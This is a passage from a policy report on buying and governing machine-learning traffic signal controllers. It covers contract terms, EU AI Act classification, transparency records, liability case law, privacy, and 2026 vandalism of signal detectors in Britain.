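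### How Cambridge, Pittsburgh and Seattle bought

The Greater Cambridge Partnership chose its supplier through an open tender, which any interested company can enter. Its slides define a smart junction as one with a control unit capable of machine learning and able to identify and prioritise different road users. VivaCity was to develop the product to the partnership's requirements during the trial. That gave the partnership some influence over the design, but it also meant nobody could inspect the finished product before choosing it.

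The 12-month term began when the sensors were installed, so the months of data collection and simulation used up part of it. The partnership wanted a first report in October 2021, a month before learned control was due to start at Robin Hood corner, and a final one in June 2022. On that schedule, the comparison with MOVA would cover about seven months, without a full summer or school year. The optional second year could make up for this, but it would be simpler to start the 12-month term on the first day of learned control.

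Under an unusual agreement recorded by Iteris, Surtrac's inventors also ran the system in Pittsburgh at first. The people who understood the software best could therefore fix it, but the city's engineers had less reason to learn how, and the city got no practice in replacing its supplier.

By October 2022, the city planned to buy an adaptive system, a central priority system and detection separately. Thompson-Graves reports that the detection supplier would have to provide open data, which the city could use to measure performance and track near misses. Researchers and carmakers could use the data too. Open data would make the city less dependent on one company, because a new adaptive system could use data from the existing detectors.

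Separate contracts also create more places where products have to fit together. Seattle's signal controller repeatedly went into flash mode when it handled several systems at once. With three suppliers, each might blame the others for such a fault. Changing even one part can be risky for a learned controller. If the city replaces cameras that detect 45 metres of queue with ones that detect 80, the policy receives inputs unlike those in its training. The contracts should therefore make someone responsible for testing the whole junction after any supplier changes its part.

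Seattle planned its project around private and university partners, many of whose contributions fell away. The city applied for its federal grant in June 2017, signed the agreement in January 2019 and amended it three times before it ended in July 2025. The city's final report to FHWA compares the original plan with what it installed:

| Purpose | 2017 plan | What the city used |
|---|---|---|
| Data links | Mobile network from a private partner | Fibre-optic cable |
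| Vehicle detection | Data service from a private partner | Loops and video |
| Cyclist detection | Phone app and roadside equipment | Cameras with trained image recognition |
| Performance monitoring | New tool from a private partner | Existing cloud product |
| Data storage | Secure store at the University of Washington | The city's own data portal |
| Adaptive control | The city's central platform | Software in the signal controllers |

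The university closed its data store in early 2020, about a year after the city signed the agreement. The city kept its objectives and changed the technology, which was sensible for such a long project. Several of the replacements were probably improvements, since fibre proved reliable and the phone app would have detected only cyclists who used it. The city was less successful at keeping its planned measurements, such as pedestrian delay.

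### Terms for a policy that can change

The public accounts of these three purchases describe parts of the arrangements but do not reproduce the contracts. Together with FHWA's templates, they cover some of the terms that a city would need for a learned controller:

| Contract term | What the public documents cover |
|---|---|
| Retesting after retraining or an update | Cambridge's slides describe training before first use. FHWA's 18 headings include software but not retraining. |
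| Ownership of data and the trained policy | Pittsburgh planned to require open detector data. Cambridge's slides do not mention who owns the policy. |
| Access to logs | FHWA has a heading for data logs, and Seattle recommends detailed ones. |
| Results for each type of road user | Cambridge planned to measure cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians separately. |
| Right to switch off | FHWA's samples cover fallback after a failure. Cambridge's pilot had a fixed term, which gave it a way out. |
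| Support if the supplier is sold or closes | FHWA has a heading for support and warranty. Cambridge's slides do not mention a supplier's closure. |

Retraining is the hardest contract term to write. An acceptance test covers only the version the city tested, and a retrained policy might treat a side road quite differently while obeying the same limits. In the earlier example of a fair test, detecting a 3-second change in average delay took about 18 weeks. A supplier that released a new policy every three months would replace each version before the city had finished testing it.

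A contract could require two levels of testing. For every update, the supplier would run the old and new policies through the same simulated days, including roadworks and failed detectors, and report the longest waits on each approach and crossing. If the results differed by more than an agreed amount, the city would also require a street trial. The supplier would keep the previous version ready, and the log would record which one was running. The same tests should follow updates to cameras and signal controllers. In Seattle, the supplier of the monitoring system had to keep adjusting it, partly because the controller software changed.

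The traffic data and the calibrated simulation of the junction are more valuable for a city to own than the trained policy, though cities may be tempted to demand the policy. It is a file of neural network weights, which is of little use without the matching sensors and software. Training is quick once the simulation exists, so a city that owned the simulation could ask another company to train a replacement. Suppliers can fairly object to handing over everything, since their general software took years to develop. They could keep that software while the city owns the local data and the simulation of its own streets.

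A right to data is useful only if the data arrive in a usable form. The Orange County Transportation Authority's *Harbor Boulevard Pilot Innovative Transit Signal Priority Study* (2025) describes a trial of bus priority at nine junctions in Fullerton, California. Problems accessing two suppliers' data interfaces delayed the authority's dashboard. Buying the detectors was also slow, and bus priority was not fully running until several months after the authority began collecting baseline data. A contract can make working data access a condition of the first payment, and evaluators can wait to collect baseline data until they know when the system will start.

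A city needs a practical way to switch off a learning controller as well as the legal right to do so. City staff should be able to return a junction to its old control from the cabinet or the control room without asking the supplier, and the contract shouldn't penalise the city for it. Omaha would have been worse off if its contract had required a minimum number of hours of adaptive control each day.

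A city can prepare for a supplier's closure through escrow, in which a third party holds the source code, the current policy and the instructions for running them, and releases them if support ends. Escrow is common for important software, but few cities have staff who could maintain an unfamiliar neural network controller from its code. A well-maintained actuated or fixed plan would protect most cities better.

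### Who pays for upkeep

Grants often pay for new equipment, but the city has to pay for repairs and staff every year afterwards. Part 940 requires an agency to identify the resources for running a system but does not provide them. FHWA reports that agencies have switched off a significant number of adaptive systems well before the end of their useful life, often because they lacked the money, staff or skill to run them.

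A city that signs a ten-year support contract also can't assume that federal grants will cover the later years. Obando (2026) reports in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* that Congress has extended the current road programmes only until 11 December 2026. A bill introduced in May would authorise $580 billion for roads, public transport and rail over five years, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026).

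ITS UK, the trade association for transport technology, warns in its *Stuck on Red* campaign that many signal controllers in Britain have reached the end of their lives or soon will. It wants the government to support a rolling fund to replace them, and argues that lower running costs would repay the money within a few years. The campaign's listed backers, Swarco, Telent, TRL and Yunex, all work in traffic technology and could gain from such a fund.

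Their interest doesn't rule out a real problem, and Highways Magazine separately reported a repair backlog of more than £80 million in England. But the case for replacing worn-out controllers is much stronger than the case for adding AI to them. Old equipment can fail and leave a junction without signals, whereas a new controller with an out-of-date timing plan will still waste green time. FHWA similarly says that adaptive systems can't make up for badly chosen basic settings. If a renewal fund paid only for equipment, councils would still have to find engineers to choose those settings.

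### How much to specify

Suppliers of new methods often argue that detailed requirements favour established products. Britain's experience with type approval supports this argument, since the government concluded that the old system had fallen behind. A specification that required every controller to calculate a cycle, splits and offsets would exclude Surtrac and a policy like the one in Lemgo, because both choose phases without a fixed cycle.

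FHWA's templates can help agencies avoid this problem. They have one set of sample requirements for systems that calculate a cycle, splits and offsets, and another for systems that do not. An agency can include both and let suppliers choose. But requirements can also be too loose. If a city asks only for "smart" signals that "reduce congestion", the supplier may meet the contract by speeding up the main road while everyone else waits longer.

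Seattle's project suggests that cities should specify strict measurements but leave the choice of technology open. A tender can let the supplier use a neural network, a scheduling program or something newer, while limiting waits for each group of road users and requiring complete logs. If the product is still under development, the city can pay in stages, first for a simulation, then for shadow running, then for one junction and then for more, and can stop after any stage that fails.

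This takes skilled staff, which small towns may not have. They could share a state or regional tender and its test results, as long as each town still checked its own junctions. FHWA reports that Pennsylvania has already turned the agency's templates into a common evaluation form for adaptive signals. With a similar form for learned controllers, each town would not have to work out its own terms for retraining.

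## What must the public be told, and who is answerable?

Few rules require a city to tell residents that a learned controller runs their traffic signals. The EU's AI Act will probably treat such a controller as high-risk from December 2027, but it exempts road traffic systems from most of the duties that would inform the public. British councils publish transparency records voluntarily, and American AI laws mostly cover other kinds of decisions. If signal timing contributes to a crash, an injured person is more likely to win damages from the road authority than from the engineer or the supplier. Courts developed the liability rules for older kinds of signals, and no court seems to have ruled on a learned one yet.

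### Is a timing controller a "safety component"?

The AI Act lists as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component can now qualify by its purpose or by the effects of its failure:

- Under the purpose test, it qualifies if it is meant "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety of persons or property".
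- Under the failure test, it qualifies if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety, or property.

A new exclusion covers systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of matters such as performance optimisation and service efficiency. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The policy in Lemgo requests a phase every second, while separate equipment enforces the minimum greens and clearance times. The supplier of such a policy can argue that its purpose is to shorten waits, and under the regulation the supplier determines the intended purpose. If the policy chose phases at random, pedestrians would still get their full clearance time, and the conflict monitor would still prevent conflicting greens. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, ERTICO, a partnership that promotes transport technology,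 similarly interprets the new text as excluding systems used solely for performance optimisation.

The opposing argument relies on the failure test, which applies whatever the supplier intended. Bad signal timing can be dangerous even when it is legal. In Chattanooga, researchers watched a motorway exit in case a queue grew back onto it, and in Park City the jam made it harder for emergency vehicles to get through. A controller that holds traffic for someone still on the crossing also has a safety purpose.

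The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support this second view. Their high-risk examples include a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. A data platform that helps improve traffic flow is not high-risk, because it "does not directly trigger changes in the traffic management". This distinction would exempt Google's Green Light but not a learned controller.

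The draft gives suppliers some support for claiming an exemption. It excludes systems that only optimise performance, and it asks regulators to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. It gives traffic lights as an example because the system protects the physical integrity of traffic management, a reason that fits a conflict monitor better than a policy choosing between two safe greens. The draft also dates from May, before the definition changed. A companion text, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even so, a supplier would be unwise to count on an exemption, because the July revision kept the failure test and the draft names traffic lights.

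### Which signals, and from when

The Act covers only AI, and one of its recitals excludes software that just carries out rules written entirely by people. SCOOT and MOVA therefore probably fall outside the Act. If SCOOT and a learned controller both caused a queue to back up onto a motorway, the Act might apply only to the learned controller.

The draft guidelines narrow the scope further. A signal system counts as high-risk only if its operator is a road authority or transport technology operator that the national government has named as a critical entity under a 2022 directive on essential services. The controller in Lemgo would qualify only if Germany had named its operator as a critical entity.

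Operators do not have to tell suppliers they are on the list. The European Commission suggests that an operator can require compliance by contract without revealing that it is listed. A resident may therefore be unable to find out whether the local signals are legally high-risk, and the company that built the controller may not know either.

The high-risk obligations were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. It postponed the obligations for road traffic systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

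Some systems will have longer to comply. If a supplier has lawfully put at least one unit of a model into use before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. This rule suits identical products better than learned controllers, which may have a different policy at every junction. It is unclear whether those policies would count as one model, or whether retraining would be a significant change. The Act as first adopted also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for existing systems intended for public authorities.

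### What residents would learn under the Act

Once the obligations apply, the supplier of a high-risk controller will have to manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The supplier can assess its own compliance, without an outside body. Most of the resulting information goes to regulators and to the city. In three places, the Act treats critical infrastructure, including road traffic, differently from most other high-risk uses:

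| Most other high-risk uses | Road traffic |
|---|---|
| Registration in an EU database, much of it public | Registration at national level |
| Public bodies assess the effect on fundamental rights before use | No such assessment |
| People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them | No such right |

Security is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy, since a public list of controllers and their weaknesses could help an attacker. But it would be a weak reason to withhold the average wait at each crossing or the weight the reward gives to pedestrians.

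One duty to inform the public may still apply. Organisations that use a high-risk system to make decisions about people must tell those people they are doing so. It is debatable whether giving one road a green light is a decision about the people waiting on the other. If it is, a city might be able to comply by putting up a sign at the junction.

### The Cambridge crossing record

Britain has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Central government departments have to complete it, but councils do so voluntarily. One such record, the Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Pedestrian Crossing Trial*, published in April 2024, describes a Starling Technologies camera that detects people and vehicles at a pedestrian crossing. This project is separate from the partnership's trial with VivaCity. The camera's image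 recognition is trained, but engineers set the rules for the signal's timing, so the system probably doesn't use learned control.

| Subject | What the record discloses | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shorter waits for pedestrians, one sensor in place of several, and better data on people walking | Where the crossing is, and by how much the tool may change the timing |
| Data | Starling keeps blurred footage for up to 30 days to train its models | How accurately the camera detects people at this crossing |
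| Human role | People set the objectives, check the installation and can review the results | Who can switch the tool off, and who watches it day to day |
| Risks | A link to a data protection assessment | Any description of the risks in the record itself |

The only accuracy figure is an average precision of 43.5 percent on a standard set of photographs of everyday objects. Average precision combines results for many kinds of object and several levels of strictness about where the software draws each outline, so the figure doesn't mean the camera misses more than half of all pedestrians. But a wheelchair user can't learn from it whether the camera will detect them in the rain.

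The entries for alternatives considered and for appeals are both "N/A". Someone who thinks they get too little time at the crossing can find an email address and the responsible official's job title, but no complaints procedure.

The record is most confusing about privacy. Its list of what the tool was designed to do includes "Track individuals across multiple sites" and "Identify individuals". The second entry adds that the tool stores no personal information, and elsewhere the record describes blurring faces and number plates. Both entries may have been meant as things the tool does not do, with the word "not" left out by mistake. A resident worried about surveillance would still find what looks like confirmation on a government website.

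According to the record, the local authority didn't fund the trial and a third party would independently validate the tool, but the record doesn't include the results. It still describes parts of the trial in the future tense, although UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology, reports that the trial has finished. UKAuthority also reports that Starling paid for the trial and wrote the paper on the results. A brief update with the validator's findings would make the record much more useful.

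### Which American rules reach a signal

The federal rules that most directly bind a city's signals are about traffic, not AI. The national manual on traffic control devices sets requirements such as what each light means and how long the yellow lasts, whatever software chooses the timing. The systems engineering rule described earlier applies when a project uses federal highway money. The White House budget office has also issued AI rules, and the 2024 version listed traffic control systems among safety-critical uses, but these rules apply to federal agencies and do not bind a city that runs its own signals.

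State AI laws have mostly covered decisions about individuals. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, applied to "consequential" decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Traffic signal timing is not a decision of that kind, even when it keeps someone waiting for three minutes.

Some city rules go further. New York City requires its agencies to report each year on algorithmic tools that materially affect the public's rights, safety or interests, which would probably include a learned signal controller. San José, California, publishes a register of its AI systems that includes software for giving buses priority at signals. Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a public impact report and council approval for surveillance technology, and the city has put its traffic cameras through that process. The ordinance covers what the cameras record but not how the signals divide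 green time.

The strongest legal tool for residents is disability law, which predates the others. In 2020 a federal court found that New York City had violated it because more than 95 percent of the city's signalled junctions gave blind pedestrians no accessible crossing information. A court later ordered the city to install accessible signals at thousands of junctions. Blind people could bring that case without knowing anything about the city's software, because the law concerns whether they can use the crossing. The law could matter more with adaptive control, since changing green times make it harder to judge by ear when to cross.

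### Who pays after a crash

If a driver runs a red light and hits someone, that driver is usually the first person liable. An injured person may also sue the road authority, arguing that bad timing contributed.

In the leading New York case, *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), people injured in a collision in Buffalo argued that a traffic signal's four-second clearance interval was too short. The state's highest court ruled for the city because an official board had studied and approved the timing. A jury could not replace the board's judgement with its own unless the study was inadequate or the plan had no reasonable basis. The court added that an authority has to keep reviewing its plan in light of how it works in practice.

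This reasoning still fits the clearance times around a learned controller, because engineers set and approve them, but it fits the policy's own choices less well. Suppose a policy regularly lets a queue reach a motorway, and a lorry hits the last car. No official approved that signal timing, so the city would have to show that it had studied how the policy behaves and kept monitoring it. Test results and logs would help the city do this, but if the logs showed that it had ignored many alerts, they would support the injured driver's claim.

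California law protects a public body from claims over a dangerous design if an authorised body or employee approved the design in advance and there is substantial evidence that the approval was reasonable. A city that let its supplier install retrained policies without first approving them might lose that protection.

English courts are reluctant to make a highway authority pay for failing to improve a road, but they may do so if the authority created the danger. In *Yetkin v Mahmood* (2010), a car hit a woman who was crossing a road in Newham, London, against the signal. Shrubs the council had planted were blocking the view. The Court of Appeal held the council liable but cut the damages by 75 percent because of her carelessness. By analogy, a council might share the blame if its signal kept people waiting so long that they predictably crossed on red. A claimant would still have to prove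 that the wait caused the crash.

The engineer who approved the signal timing seldom pays damages personally, because employers are generally responsible for their staff's mistakes at work. A licensed engineer can still face professional discipline.

Suppliers' liability has often depended on their contract with the city or on proof that a product was defective. A new EU directive explicitly treats software as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can take into account a product's ability to keep learning, and a maker remains responsible for updates under its control, which should include a retrained policy. The directive covers injury and property damage, but not traffic delays.

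### Consent at a junction

People can refuse a phone app, but most can't avoid every junction that uses sensors. European privacy law therefore doesn't usually require their consent. A public body may process personal data when this is necessary for a task in the public interest, provided it limits what it collects and keeps the data safe.

The AI Act normally requires a company to get informed consent from the "subjects" of a test if it tests a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test. If that included every driver and pedestrian who passed through, no city could run a street trial under this provision, so regulators will probably have to adopt a narrower reading.

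How much privacy people lose depends on the sensor. Loops and radar units don't capture images. A camera can capture faces and number plates, so people have to trust the software to blur or discard them and the operator not to change the software later.

Some people in the United States object strongly to cameras that identify them. NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) found reports of damage to the company's number-plate cameras in at least 36 states. Flock's chief executive told NPR that cities control how long they keep the data and who receives it. Flock's cameras don't time signals, but signal cameras may look similar to passers-by.

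### The attacks on British detectors

In 2026, people in several parts of Britain, some from a group called the Blade Runners, began cutting the cables of traffic signal detectors. People who damaged the cameras that enforce London's clean-air charge used the same name in 2023. Unlike the signal detectors, those cameras read number plates.

In the largest reported wave of attacks, vandals damaged about 200 detector units at around 50 sites in Cambridgeshire between 4 and 21 May (McGachy, 2026, *Traffic lights vandalised across Cambridgeshire*). Most were in Cambridge, including some on Cherry Hinton Road, and one attack hit a crossing outside a primary school in Histon. No report suggests that the vandals were looking for learned controllers.

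The group claimed responsibility for damaging ten sensors at two sets of lights in Sleaford, Lincolnshire. Lincolnshire County Council's *LCC condemns action after traffic light damage in Sleaford* puts the repairs at around £8,000, or £800 per sensor. At the same rate, repairing the damage in Cambridgeshire would cost about £160,000.

The attacks continued into September. IBTimes UK's *UK Conspiracy Theorists Cut Traffic Scanner Wires Over 'Surveillance' Fears* (2026) reports two arrests in Ilfracombe, Devon. Daily Baltic's *UK group damages hundreds of smart traffic lights* (2026) cites a Guardian account of what may be the same incident, in which an older woman climbed a ladder with bolt cutters while an older man held the ladder.

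The traffic signal sensors use a phased array, a group of small antennas that can steer a radio beam without moving. In one video, a man spoke of "finding phased array weaponry on our streets", but the sensors are not weapons. Armies use phased arrays, and so do civilian radars. Anthony Gent, the Lincolnshire engineer in charge of traffic signals, compared the sensors to those in cars with adaptive cruise control. The signal sensors detect approaching vehicles and people on the crossing, and they do not photograph faces or number plates.

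Cutting the cables creates some danger, although the safety layers described earlier still prevent conflicting greens. Gent warned that drivers may be tempted to run a red light when a junction works badly. A signal that no longer detects a slow walker may also be unable to give that person extra time to cross. Warwickshire County Council's *Traffic camera vandalism* adds that repairs cause more roadworks and delays and take money from planned maintenance. The council rejected claims that the detectors make people ill.

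The councils' answers are right about radar units, but they don't apply to every device on a signal pole. The camera in the Cambridge trial captured images of people, although Starling blurred them before using them for training. A council that says its signals never record anyone would be wrong at a crossing like that one, and the mistake could discredit its accurate statements about radar. A label on each pole could give the type of sensor, whether it records images and how long they are kept. Labels would help residents who want to know what is there, though they might not persuade the Blade Runners, since Daily Baltic reports that official explanations have not ended the fears.

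The councils also said little about who gets priority, which is a better reason for concern than radar. Mirjalili (2026) argues in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* that cities should set their public goals before choosing the technology. Parents can't object to how a signal near a school weighs children on foot against a full bus and a line of cars unless the council publishes that choice.
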